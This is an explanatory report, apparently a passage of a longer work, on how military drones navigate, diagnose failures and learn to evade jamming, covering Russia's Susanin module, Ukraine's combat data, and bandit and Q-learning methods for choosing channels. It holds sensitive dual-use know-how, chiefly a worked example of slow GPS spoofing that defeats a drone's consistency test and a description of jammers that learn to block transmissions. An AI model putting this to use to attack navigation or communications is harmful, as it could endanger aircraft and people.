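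An operator can ignore a false alarm, but a drone that learns from every alarm would add it to its library. In the first example, the drone would add about four false emitters for each real one. Most of the false entries would be familiar transmitters that the drone had received badly, perhaps because of a reflection or because it was banking. When one of these transmitters appeared again, the drone might match it to the false entry and treat a friendly radio as a threat. An opponent might also provoke such mistakes on purpose.

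The designers could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more new emitters. They could also make the drone wait for a second alarm before it learned anything. If the two alarms were independent, about 90 new emitters and 8 familiar ones would set off both, so 92% of the double alarms would be real. In practice the alarms are rarely independent, because a reflection that distorts a signal now will probably still distort it a second later. A second reading is better evidence if it comes from another drone, or from the same drone after it has moved.

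### Navigation by satellite, motion and camera

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors or drones into one estimate. A common combination is satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The computer uses these measurements to estimate how far and in which direction the drone has travelled. Jamming cannot affect the inertial measurements, but small errors build up until a satellite reading corrects them. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes this combination on an early version of the Geran, Russia's name for its Shahed-type drones. The combination kept the drone from straying too far from its route when the satellite signal was disrupted.

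A downward-facing camera can help a drone estimate its position in two ways. The first is to measure how the ground moves between one picture and the next. Walczak, Szykuła and colleagues combined these measurements with inertial readings in simulated and real tests (*Fusion of Optical Flow and Dead Reckoning Algorithms for UAV Navigation*). This limits the build-up of errors but does not remove it. The second is to compare the camera's view with a stored image of the ground. The drone's computer scores how similar the view is to the image at many positions and takes the best match as the drone's location. This is less reliable over a large field, which may give dozens of poor matches, than over a road junction, which gives one clear match.

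Russia has put the second method on the Geran-4 and Geran-5, in a module called Susanin. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an entry on the module on 5 October 2026 and asked the public who makes it. According to Centrum.cz's *Kyjev shání výrobce ruského modulu Susanin*, the agency says that Susanin supplements satellite and inertial navigation.

Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, says in UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* that ordinary Google satellite images are good enough for basic navigation. He says Russia already used the technology on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

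Weather and light are more of a problem. *Terrain relative navigation based on deep feature template matching and visual odometry* (Rulko, 2025) says the main obstacle to this kind of navigation is the mismatch between the stored map and the camera's view, since season, weather, vegetation and light change how the ground looks. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* reports that Susanin is less accurate than satellite navigation and works noticeably worse at night. TSN's *Дрони навчились обходити українську РЕБ*, which draws on Business Insider, lists cloud, rain and fog as further problems and says the system suits fixed targets because it cannot find moving ones.

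Both sides in the war say that Susanin is in use, but neither gives a measured accuracy. In Gazeta.Ru's *Россия начала использовать систему «Сусанин» для ударов по Украине* (2026), a Russian war correspondent claims that Ukraine shoots down few Gerans once they are more than 100 kilometres past the front line. He also says that the dense defences are within those first 100 kilometres, so even if his claim is true, the low losses farther in would be little evidence of how well Susanin works.

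Nobody has reported that Susanin learns from its flights. If people load newer pictures before launch, that is a level 1 update.

### A sudden error and a slow one

A drone with several sensors can test each satellite reading before using it. Suppose the other sensors predict the drone's position with a standard deviation of 20 metres, satellite navigation has a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the two positions differ by 90 metres along one axis.

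The computer squares the disagreement and divides it by the sum of the two variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

90² ÷ (20² + 5²) = 8,100 ÷ 425 ≈ 19

If both estimates are sound, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the result will exceed 6.63 only 1% of the time. A result of 19 is well above that, so the drone rejects the satellite reading. With these sensors, the cut-off is a disagreement of about 53 metres.

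The test shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. If the drone has matched its camera image to the wrong village, it may discard a correct satellite reading. Correct readings will also fail the test 1% of the time, so a designer might require several failures in a row before the drone stops using satellites altogether.

A spoofer can evade this test by shifting the false position gradually. Suppose the false position starts at the drone's true position and moves 10 metres further away before each check. The first result is 10² ÷ 425, or about 0.24, so the drone accepts the reading. Because satellite navigation is normally the more accurate source, the drone then moves its estimate 94% of the way towards the false position. The next prediction starts from there, so the disagreement is only about 10.6 metres.

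After nine checks, the satellite position is wrong by 90 metres, an error the drone rejected when it came all at once. If the prediction's uncertainty returns to 20 metres before each check, no result has been above 0.3. The false readings have gradually corrupted the prediction used to detect them.

To detect the drift, the drone needs a position estimate that the satellite readings have not influenced. Inertial sensors can provide one for a while, but their errors grow. If the standard deviation of the inertial estimate has reached 200 metres, a 90-metre disagreement with the satellite position scores only 0.2. The same disagreement with a separate camera match, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, would again score 19. Camera navigation can therefore help against spoofing as well as jamming, as long as the computer also searches the map beyond the area around its false position.

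### Finding an emitter with several drones

Several drones can locate an emitter by comparing what they receive. If two of them can measure the signal's direction, lines drawn from the drones in those directions should cross close to the emitter. A two-degree error shifts a line by about 175 metres at five kilometres. The estimate is much worse if the drones are close together or in line with the emitter, because the lines are then almost parallel.

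The drones can also compare arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a pulse reaches one drone a microsecond later than another drone, the first is about 300 metres further from the emitter. The places that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third drone gives a second curve, and the emitter should be where the two cross, although they sometimes cross twice. The drones' clocks have to agree closely, since an error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by about 30 metres.

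DiSCO, which merged readings from several drones in the July 2026 flight test, could use either method or both. Both methods require the drones to know their own positions, which they often get from satellites, along with the time for their clocks. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation can therefore make itself harder to locate, and a spoofer that shifts every drone's reported position 90 metres east will shift the emitter's estimated position by the same amount.

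## How can anyone tell why a mission failed?

To learn from a failed mission, a person or a program has to work out which recorded measurements and events explain the loss. This step is called failure analysis. If a drone crashed because its battery was dying but the analyst blames a jammer, the next mission data file will describe a jammer that never existed, and the next drone may take off with an equally bad battery.

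*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a collection of drone flight logs, distinguishes faults, anomalies and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a loose connector. An anomaly is a departure from expected behaviour, and a failure is the loss of a function the drone needs. Logs mostly record anomalies, so the analyst has to infer the fault, and very different faults can look alike in the logs. *RESAM* (Al Islam, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone owner who asked an online forum for help with warnings about satellite positioning, altitude and a gyroscope. The forum's experts traced the problem to the power supply, which none of the warnings mentioned.

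### One crash with six possible causes

If the reconnaissance drone lost its control link eight minutes into a flight and hit a hillside twenty seconds later, an ordinary autopilot log would contain much of what an investigator needs. Kabaoglu and Sariel's logs come from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot that can record acceleration, speed, satellite position, altitude, magnetic field, voltage, current and motor commands. The investigator would also want the radio's signal strength and noise level, and the ground station's log.

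| Possible cause | Records that point to it | Why they may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise on the control channel rises while the operator's transmitter works normally | The noise may come from friendly equipment, or from the drone itself |
| Terrain | Signal strength falls, noise stays level, and the map shows a hill between drone and operator | There may be a jammer behind the hill as well |
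| Weak battery | Voltage sags when the motors work hard, before the link fails | Radio or navigation warnings may be all that anyone notices |
| Antenna fault | The signal is weaker than on earlier flights at the same distance, or drops when the drone turns one way | At long range it looks much like terrain |
| Software error | The drone changes mode without a command, while power and radio readings are normal | Sound software may have reacted to a bad sensor reading |
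| Pilot | The ground station's log of stick movements matches the manoeuvre that caused the crash | The drone's log shows commands received, which may differ from commands given |

Signal and noise need to be measured separately. Some receivers report only the total power they pick up, which rises when a jammer switches on, so a failing link can look stronger than a healthy one. A rise in noise also doesn't show who caused it. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, says that about 3% of his team's sorties failed because Ukrainian forces had turned on their own jammers without warning.

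Civil accidents show that a fault in a drone can look like an electronic attack. When a British police drone drifted out of sight over Poole in 2020 and communication ceased, the cause was a disconnected battery, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022). The AAIB also reported that one drone in a display swarm of 540 climbed out of its permitted area because its estimates of position and altitude were wrong. The operator and manufacturer blamed vibration, possibly from a worn motor. An analyst who saw the same log on a battlefield might well have suspected spoofing.

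The log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes a drone at Georgia Tech that shot upwards after landing, and reports that the flight controller had recorded constant throttle inputs although the pilot had made none. Only a record from the pilot's end could settle a case like that.

Time stamps help to separate causes from consequences if the clocks agree. Suppose the drone logs a voltage dip at 12:08:14 and the ground station logs the loss of the link at 12:08:16. The battery looks like the cause. But if the drone's clock is three seconds slow, the dip came at 12:08:17, a second after the link failed, and the motors may have caused it by drawing more current as the drone climbed to regain the signal.

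Sometimes the cause is never found. A pilot whose model aircraft crashed suspected that companies at a nearby distribution centre were jamming their employees' phones. According to sUAS News' *AAIB investigation to Brian Taylor AT6, (UAS registration n/a)* (2021), investigators received confirmation that no jammers were operating there, and nobody could find a fault that explained the loss of communication. The right label for that loss is "unknown", and a training set with only the labels "jamming" and "not jamming" would force a guess.

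### Fault trees and replay

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a crash back through the events that could have caused it. At each branch, the analyst asks whether any one of the events below would have been enough, or whether several had to happen together.

Losing the control link should not have been enough to crash the reconnaissance drone, because it was programmed to fly home if that happened. The return flight must also have failed, either separately or from the same cause. A dying battery could explain both failures, as could a jammer that blocked satellite navigation as well as the control link. A hill could explain the lost link, but the analyst would still have to explain why the drone flew into it.

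Investigators could check possible causes in the order used in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016), which explains why a drone entered forbidden airspace by checking first the pilot's commands, then the remote control, then the drone's components. This is efficient, but an analyst who stops at the first plausible cause will miss combinations of causes. The AAIB's account of a 2021 crash in Rugby, for example, includes magnetic interference, a battery warning, and a pilot who lost sight of the drone while reading messages on his controller.

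Engineers can use replay to test one explanation at a time. They feed the recorded sensor readings and commands into the same version of the software and check whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, they change one input, such as by removing the false satellite readings, and run it again. Simulators such as *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) can run PX4 and another common autopilot, ArduPilot, faster than real time, so engineers can try many variations.

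Once the simulated drone leaves the path the real one flew, the remaining recorded readings no longer show what its sensors would detect. The simulator has to generate new readings, so its results are only as good as its model of the terrain, the sensors and the jammer.

Engineers can also repeat part of a failure on the real equipment. A Velos V3 helicopter drone crashed in Wales in March 2025 on its first flight with a new transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and position. The AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) reports that fire destroyed the drone, but investigators recovered data from the ground control unit. CHIRP, a British aviation safety reporting programme, describes tests that appear to concern the same accident. When testers disconnected the radio, every control channel held its last value. In the accident, the values had changed, and differently across channels,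 so interference was more likely than a complete loss of connection. The AAIB concluded that the drone's own transponder had probably contributed to the interference.

### What the drone can work out for itself

In flight, a drone can compare its battery voltage, radio noise and navigation sensor readings, and it can run small experiments. If the signal comes back when the drone climbs, terrain was probably blocking it. If another channel works, the interference probably covers only part of the band. If the signal returns whenever the drone turns, that suggests the antenna is the cause. These guesses are often good enough for choosing a response, because climbing may restore the link even if the diagnosis is wrong, but they are a weaker basis for lessons applied to other flights.

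Al Islam and colleagues give different example requirements for detecting problems during a flight and for finding them in the logs afterward. An onboard detector might have to raise an alarm within three seconds, find 90% of the problems and be right in 90% of its alarms. A detector that examines logs after the flight could be allowed more false alarms, but might have to find 99% of the problems and explain each result to the pilot.

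A drone that loses its link cannot tell from its own readings whether the ground station stopped transmitting. People can check the station and compare the drone's records with those of other drones. If drones lose the link over the same ridge every week, the ridge is the likely cause, but a jammer is more likely if they lose it there on only one day.

The wreck may reveal a broken connector or a damaged antenna, but the cause of the failure can still be unclear. In the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the operator recovered the wreck and found that the navigation module was faulty, but could not determine whether the fault was in hardware or software. A Tekever AR3 drone probably crashed because of a failed servo, a small motor that moves a control surface. The AAIB notes that the system recorded the commands to the servos but not their actual positions, which would have been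 the most direct evidence.

### How well do programs read flight logs?

Al Islam and colleagues trained neural networks on logs of normal flights, then tested them on logs that drone owners had posted to a forum. The networks found 95–100% of vibration anomalies, depending on the direction of the vibration, while a fixed limit from the autopilot's documentation found 15–79%. In the worst direction, 39% of the network's alarms were false. About half of the test logs contained an anomaly, so the proportion of false alarms would be higher in everyday use, where problems are rarer.

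More recent work uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), researchers inserted a sensor failure into each of seven simulated logs, and a language model found the failure in all seven. Because all seven logs contained a fault, this result doesn't show how often the model would report a fault in a healthy drone.

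These results provide little evidence about jamming. Kabaoglu and Sariel's collection contains 1,396 real flights totaling over 52 hours, but fewer than five of those hours include satellite positions, because most of the flights were indoors. Kabaoglu and Sariel also warn that their labels mark the region of a log where something went wrong, not the moment it began. A program trained on such labels might not learn which anomaly came first.

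### The drones that never came back

The most informative records are often missing because they are lost with the drone. Suppose 100 drones fly and 40 are lost. Of those 40, 30 encountered jamming, compared with 6 of the 60 that returned. Records from the returning drones alone would put the jamming rate at 10%, but the rate across all 100 flights was 36%.

Of the 100 drones, 36 met jamming, but an analyst who has only the returned records will calculate that 6 of 60, or 10%, did. The records are even more misleading about the danger. Of the 36 jammed drones, 30 were lost, compared with 10 of the other 64, yet jamming looks harmless in the records because every jammed drone in them survived.

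More flights will not correct this if the same kinds of drone keep disappearing. Without any information about the 40 lost drones, the analyst can say only that between 6% and 46% of the drones met jamming. The share is 6% if none of the lost drones met jamming and 46% if all of them did.

Telemetry, the readings a drone transmits during the flight, can fill some of the gap, but jamming may block it too. Suppose useful readings arrive from 8 of the 10 drones lost for other reasons but only 6 of the 30 lost after jamming. The analyst now has 74 records, 12 of which show jamming, so the estimate rises to only 16%.

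A small random sample of the losses would be more useful. If investigators chose 8 of the 40 at random and found that 6 had encountered jamming, they would estimate that 30 of the 40 had, and reach the correct total of 36%. Eight cases leave a wide margin of error, and investigators in a war cannot choose wrecks at random, but a random sample would at least not be biased towards the drones that survived.

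Flight logs also omit missions that never take off, so they don't show when jamming has kept drones on the ground. Jajcay found that 43% of his team's sorties hit their target. When he included missions that the team had declined because of weather, technical problems or interference, the success rate fell to 20–30%.

### What a last message costs

A drone needs little bandwidth to send a brief summary of its condition. Twenty readings of two bytes each, sent once a second, need only 320 bits per second. A raw recording of a radio band 20 megahertz wide, at four bytes per sample, needs 640 million bits per second, two million times as much. The summary may show that noise rose before the crash, but an engineer would usually need some of the raw recording to describe an unfamiliar jammer. The drone could save the few seconds around the first sign of trouble and try to send those, if it survives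 long enough.

Transmitting also uses power, occupies a channel, and gives an opponent a signal that could reveal the drone's location. A designer might therefore keep the drone silent until something goes wrong, but by then the link may be lost.

Jajcay recommends improving the connection with a relay drone that hovers between the operator and the mission drone and passes signals on. The relay could also keep a copy of the mission drone's last readings and bring them back. But it is another aircraft to buy and protect, and a jammer may reach both drones.

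Records on the operator's side survive more often, but they contain less. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process* (2018) found motor speeds and battery use in a drone's internal logs, but much less data in logs from the pilot's tablet. Witnesses can also help. One heard the model aircraft's engine still running after the crash, which is evidence against engine failure, but no witness could have heard interference on the radio channel.

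### Did the jammer work?

Success can be as hard to label as failure. If a drone jams a radar and then stops detecting it, the jamming may have made the radar stop transmitting. But the crew may instead have switched it off to avoid being located, or moved it, or the drone may have flown behind a hill. Successful jamming can also look like failure, because a jammed radar can keep transmitting while its crew see nothing useful on their screens.

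Suppose drones jam one type of radar 100 times, and it goes quiet within a minute 40 times. A program that counts silence as success would rate the jamming 40% effective. But if these radars go quiet within a minute 30% of the time when nobody jams them, about 30 of the 40 successes would have happened without the jammer. To learn that, someone has to record what the radars do when they aren't being jammed. Ideally the drone would leave its jammer off on randomly chosen occasions, which is reasonable on a test range but much harder to ask of a crew in danger.

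Reporters from The Kyiv Independent saw a soldier named Anton operate an antenna that turned towards a Russian drone. The drone crashed soon afterwards, but their report explains that Ukraine's Air Force had intercepted it. A log containing only the jamming and the crash would have wrongly suggested that the antenna brought the drone down.

Rewards can distort the record further. Under Ukraine's ePoints system, units earn points for each confirmed strike and spend them on drones, electronic warfare equipment and other items. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* says the system also helps identify the most effective technologies. But an explosion on video is easier to confirm than a broken radio link. Yaroslav Filimonov, head of the Ukrainian jammer manufacturer Kvertus, told Army Technology (2026) that the points do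 not hinder electronic warfare, though he suggested standardising how units confirm its effects.

According to UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026), another Ukrainian system records the circumstances of each successful action against a drone so that commanders can spread the methods that work. Commanders also need records of the failures, because a method that worked in 50 of 60 attempts looks the same in a list of successes as one that worked in 50 of 500.

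### Who has Ukraine's combat data?

Jajcay's figures are a rare first-hand breakdown of drone losses. He served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a team flying small attack drones. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties, Ukrainian jamming in about 3%, and interference from other drones in at least 3%. In about another 10%, the drone reached the target but its warhead did not explode. If these categories do not overlap, only about 10% of sorties failed for other reasons, such as batteries, terrain or pilots.

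He does not explain how the team distinguished jamming from signal loss caused by terrain. The drones had no satellite receiver, compass or inertial navigation, and he says they often lost the radio link near the ground, close to the target. Enemy jammers were often operating there too. Hills and buildings may therefore have caused some of the 31%, although jamming would probably still be the largest single cause.

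Ukraine now records drone missions in a central system called Mission Control. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine has deployed unified drone management system in two months* (2026) says drone operations moved to the system on 23 January 2026, and that by 6 March it held more than 150,000 reports, or at least 3,500 a day. Each crew enters the type of drone, launch point, route and mission, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control drone command and control*. The ministry expects better coordination with electronic warfare units, but does not mention an entry for the cause of a loss. Investigators could still use the routes to see whether losses cluster in one place, such as a valley, and look for a cause there.

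The data Ukraine shares for training AI is mostly images. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use Brave1 Dataroom, which includes visual and thermal images of aerial targets (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Developers must first pass a security check. In March 2026 the defence minister also invited allies to train models on Ukrainian data (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). He said they could do so without direct access to sensitive information (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*).

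Britain became the first foreign partner with access to another platform, Avengers AI Labs, under an agreement signed in August. Up to 12 companies can get access to the data, which includes more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks and drones, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*.

The published results concern target identification. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The ministry's own figure comes without a rate of false identifications, and it does not show whether anyone can use the video to work out why a drone lost its link. The picture may break up just before a crash,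 but flying behind a hill can break it up in much the same way as flying near a jammer.

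## What can a drone learn during a mission?

A drone can learn which radio channels work more easily than it can learn why a mission failed. Its radio link succeeds or fails many times a second, and the drone can learn from each result in time to use it on the same mission. A crash happens only once and often destroys the drone's records.

### Trying channels and counting replies

The hypothetical reconnaissance drone can use five channels. It sends a short status message on one of them, and the ground station, which listens on all five, replies on the same channel with the operator's next command. A jammer blocks some of the channels some of the time, and the drone has no record of the jammer's pattern.

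Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. For example, a drone might learn which channel to use for its next message. The state is the information it has when it chooses, such as its height, the noise on each channel and which channels failed recently. The action is the choice itself, here the channel. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 if the reply arrives and 0 if it doesn't.

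The simplest version leaves out the state, which makes it a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. A gambler facing five machines sees only the result of the one he plays. Testing a poor machine uses coins he could have put into a better one, but if he stops testing too soon, he may settle on the wrong machine. The drone is in the same position, because when it sends a message on channel 2, it learns nothing about the other four channels.

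Regret measures how many replies the drone missed by not knowing in advance which channel would turn out to be best. It is the number of replies the drone would have received by using that channel throughout, minus the number it did receive. If channel 4 was best and would have delivered 900 of 1,000 replies, and the drone received 700, its regret is 200.

A drone that takes the state into account can learn more, for example that channel 3 usually works after channel 2 fails, but it needs more experience. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table that estimates the long-term reward for each action in each state. If the state is the channel the drone last used and the one the jammer last blocked, the table has 25 states and 125 entries, compared with five for the bandit. If the state covers the last two rounds, the table has 3,125 entries. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural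 network, which can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones but usually needs a lot of training.

### The Exp3 algorithm

Exp3 is a standard algorithm for bandit problems in which an opponent may control the rewards. It gives each channel i a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Turn the weights into probabilities. With K channels whose weights add up to W, the probability of choosing channel i is pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ ÷ W + γ ÷ K. The setting γ (gamma) reserves a share of the choices for trying channels at random.
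2. Draw a channel using these probabilities, and send the message.
3. Divide the reward by the probability of the channel used. This gives that channel's estimated reward, and every other channel gets an estimate of zero.
4. Multiply the weight of the channel used by e raised to the power of γ × (estimated reward) ÷ K.

The division in step 3 corrects for the rewards the drone could not observe on a channel while it was using others. If it uses a channel one time in five, it counts each reward there five times to make up for the four times it used another channel.

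For 1,000 messages, the usual formula sets γ at about 0.068. The drone starts with a 20% chance of choosing each channel. If it picks channel 3 and a reply arrives, the estimated reward is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and the weight of channel 3 rises from 1 to about 1.07. The drone then has a 21.0% chance of choosing channel 3 next time and a 19.7% chance of choosing each of the others. If no reply arrives, the weights stay the same, so the drone becomes less likely to choose a bad channel only when other channels succeed. The chance of choosing it never falls below γ ÷ K, or about 1.4%, so the drone can still find out if the jammer has moved elsewhere.

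### What the guarantee is worth

The standard bound says that Exp3's expected regret over T messages, averaged over its random choices, is at most:

2√(e − 1) × √(TK ln K)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. With five channels, the limit is about 235 replies in 1,000 messages and 744 in 10,000, if engineers set γ to suit the number of messages.

To see what these limits mean, take a case in which one channel delivers 90% of replies and the other four deliver 50%.

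| Messages | Limit on expected regret | Replies Exp3 guarantees on average | Replies from choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 16 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 235 | 665 | 580 |
| 10,000 | 744 | 8,256 | 5,800 |

The guarantee is useless at 100 messages, because even a drone that ignored its experience should do far better than the guaranteed minimum. It becomes valuable over longer periods, because the limit rises only about threefold when the number of messages rises tenfold.

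Exp3 will often do better than this bound, because the bound covers the worst case. A simpler drone might try each channel 20 times and then stay with the best. In the example, it would lose about 32 replies during the trial and then have about a 99% chance of picking the right channel. But if the jammer switches to that channel at message 101, this drone will stay there and lose the remaining 900 messages. Exp3's bound holds for this jamming pattern and any other the opponent plans before the flight.

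Short missions leave little time to learn. In Krayani's simulations, the drone receives a set of commands every 50 milliseconds. At that rate, 1,000 messages take 50 seconds and 10,000 take more than eight minutes. A drone that crosses a jammed valley in 30 seconds can exchange 600 messages. The limit for 600 messages is 182, or 30% of the total. If the drone's radio needs a second to change channel and confirm the link, it can test only about 30 choices on the way across.

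### A jammer that reacts, and one that learns

Regret becomes a poor measure of success when the jammer reacts to the drone. If a jammer always blocks the channel the drone used for its previous message, a drone that chooses among five channels at random will get through about 80% of the time. The mission records will show that each channel was free about 80% of the time, so no single channel will look much better than the drone's own choices, and its regret will be close to zero. But the drone would have lost every message after the first if it had stayed on one channel, and none if it had changed channel every time.

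The bound assumes that the jammer commits itself before the drone chooses, so it doesn't apply to a jammer fast enough to react to the drone's choice. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* that modern jammers can detect a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds. A jammer that fast could wait for the drone to transmit and then block the message before it ends.

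The jammer can also treat its own task as a bandit problem. Earlier researchers had applied Q-learning to jamming. In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) simulated a jammer that learned what type of signal to send, how much power to use and what share of the time to transmit. It estimated its success by listening to the receiver's acknowledgements. Its reward was higher when more packets failed and lower when it used more power.

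Power and timing can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm tests a grid of them and uses a finer grid in each round. Within a round, it picks the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln t ÷ n), where t is the number of steps and n is how often it has tried that option. After 100 steps, an option with an average of 0.8 over 50 trials scores 1.23, while one with an average of 0.6 over five trials scores 1.96, so the algorithm tries the second one again in case its early results were unlucky.

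When the transmitter never changed, the jammer came close to the strategy it would have used with full information. This took more than 50,000 packets, or about 10,000 when the algorithm discarded clearly poor options. At 20 packets a second, 10,000 packets would take over eight minutes. When the transmitter changed its power rapidly, the jammer fell behind because it was still averaging over old results. It kept up better when it used only recent ones.

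Amuru and colleagues left fully adversarial opponents to later work. Their results still suggest that a drone could defend itself by changing its transmissions faster than a jammer can relearn them, or by disguising its acknowledgements so that the jammer has no reliable reward to learn from.

### Predicting the jammer's next move

If the jammer follows a rule, the drone may do better by learning the rule than by scoring its own channels. Liu and colleagues tested this idea by comparing four ways of learning on a simulated radar rather than a drone. The radar chose one of three frequencies for each of four parts of a pulse, which gave it 81 options.

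Two of the three methods, Exp3 and a deep Q-network, already existed. In the third, action modelling, the radar measured which frequencies the jammer had used and calculated how all 81 options would have performed against them. By their formula, if the five-channel drone could also see exactly what the jammer did each time, its limit for 1,000 messages would fall from 235 to about 80.

The fourth method, opponent modelling, also predicted the jammer's moves. The radar counted what the jammer had done after each recent sequence of moves. If the jammer had used the lowest frequency on seven of the ten occasions when a certain sequence came up, the radar gave that move a 70% chance the next time the sequence occurred.

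The table shows roughly how many pulses each method needed before the radar's signal was consistently about twice as strong as the interference and noise combined, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Method | Jammer with fixed habits | Jammer that follows a rule based on the last two pulses | Jammer with a partly random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 9,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Deep Q-network | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 million |
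| Action modelling | 1,500 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Opponent modelling | 8 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

The simulated radar sent 1,000 pulses a second, so it could have collected 1.2 million results in 20 minutes. A drone exchanging 20 messages a second would need almost 17 hours to collect as many. It would take less than two minutes to exchange the 2,200 messages for opponent modelling. These times are only a rough guide, and a drone with five channels has a different problem.

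Opponent modelling did so well partly because the jammers in the test never changed their rules and the radar could detect which frequencies they had used. A jammer that was also learning would have no fixed rule for the radar to find.

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on regret for opponent modelling, using a stricter measure that compares the radar with the best option for each pulse instead of the best single option. But the limit grows with the number of possible histories. Just two radar pulses can form 6,561 sequences, and for that number the limit over 10,000 pulses is about 34,000, more than three times the radar's maximum possible loss. Because the limit is too high to be informative, the evidence for the method comes from the simulations.

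*A Novel Resource Allocation for Anti-jamming in Cognitive-UAVs* (Krayani, Alam and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that uses prediction to choose channels for its command link. The method, active inference, comes from a theory of how brains work. As in Krayani's thesis, the drone compares each signal with what it has learned to expect. If the difference is large, it takes this as a sign that it chose a bad channel, and becomes less likely to choose that channel again and more likely to choose the others. For example, if each of five channels had a 20% chance of being chosen, a large difference might cut the bad channel's chance to 12% and raise each of the others to 22%. The drone also updates its estimate of where the jammer will go next.

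In a simulation by Krayani and colleagues, the drone had 50 blocks of spectrum to choose from, and the jammer either stayed on certain blocks, swept across them or picked them at random. The researchers report that active inference beat random channel changes and learned faster than Q-learning. But if the random jammer picks each block independently and with equal probability, no method can predict its next choice from its past ones. An advantage against the random jammer would therefore suggest that its simulated choices had some pattern or that the result was partly luck. The researchers left the study of smart jammers, which react to the drone, to later work.

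### Choosing, adjusting and retraining

Choosing among approved channels is a level 3 response. Changing a setting (level 4) or retraining a model (level 5) requires a different kind of evidence.

| | Choosing a channel | Adjusting a setting | Retraining a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pick one of five channels | Change how long to wait before turning back | Teach the recognition model a new jammer |
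| Data | Up to thousands of messages per flight | One example each time the link fails | Many recordings of new and familiar signals |
| Computing | A few sums per message | A few sums per failure | Often billions of operations |
| Feedback | Whether the reply arrived | What would have happened with a different wait | The correct label for each signal |

A setting, such as how long to wait after losing the link, may be harder to learn than a channel, even though it is only one number. If the drone waits four seconds, turns back and regains the link on the way home, its data won't show whether the link would have returned in the sixth second had it stayed. To find out, it would sometimes have to wait longer, which could put it in danger. With only two or three lost links per flight, it might need dozens of flights to compare waiting times.

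Retraining takes the most computing power. A simple neural network needs roughly six operations per weight for each training example, so a network with a million weights needs about 60 billion operations for one pass through 10,000 examples, compared with a few dozen for an Exp3 update. Many onboard computers could manage such a pass if they had time and power to spare. The lack of labels is a bigger obstacle, because nobody is there to label an unfamiliar signal as a jammer or something else. If the drone uses its own guesses as labels, it may train on its mistakes.

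Krayani's 2022 thesis describes a compromise in which the drone defends itself in flight and learns the new jammer's behaviour after landing. In simulated 30-second flights, a jammer sent false commands to push the drone off course, an attack closer to spoofing than to ordinary jamming. The drone detected the attack, estimated the attacker's signal and subtracted it from the received signal. This recovered the original commands well enough to correct the route.

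After the flight, the computer used the stored prediction errors to build a second model of the commands and the attacker together. On later flights the same attacker returned with different timing, and the drone switched to whichever of the two models fitted better. Its prediction errors fell, so by the test of presenting the same jammer twice, it had learned from the first encounter, at least in simulation. However, Krayani assumed that the attacker's power stayed the same during the attacks.

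Each stored model also adds computation, because the drone has to run all of them before the next commands arrive. With ten models, it must make ten times as many predictions in the same 50 milliseconds as it would with one. Its designers will eventually have to merge or delete some models, which could erase what the drone learned about an old jammer that is still in use.

### From simulation to flight

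All four studies tested these learning methods in simulation. Elsewhere in the thesis, Krayani used real radio equipment to record signals for a different task, detecting unusual activity in a radio band. L3Harris and Shield AI used real aircraft in their July 2026 flight test, but they reported rerouting rather than learning.

The simulated rewards are less ambiguous than a real drone's would be. In the active inference study, the drone has perfect information about how its radio channel weakens and distorts signals, and Krayani's main tests assume a clear line of sight to the ground station. A real drone that gets no reply cannot reliably determine whether the jammer blocked its message, the jammer blocked the reply, or a hill blocked both.

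If the drone flies behind a hill for ten seconds, it may lose 200 replies in a row. The version of Exp3 above would not change its weights, because it updates them only after a success. A learner that lowers a channel's score each time it fails could end up avoiding its best channel, because it was using that channel most when it reached the hill.

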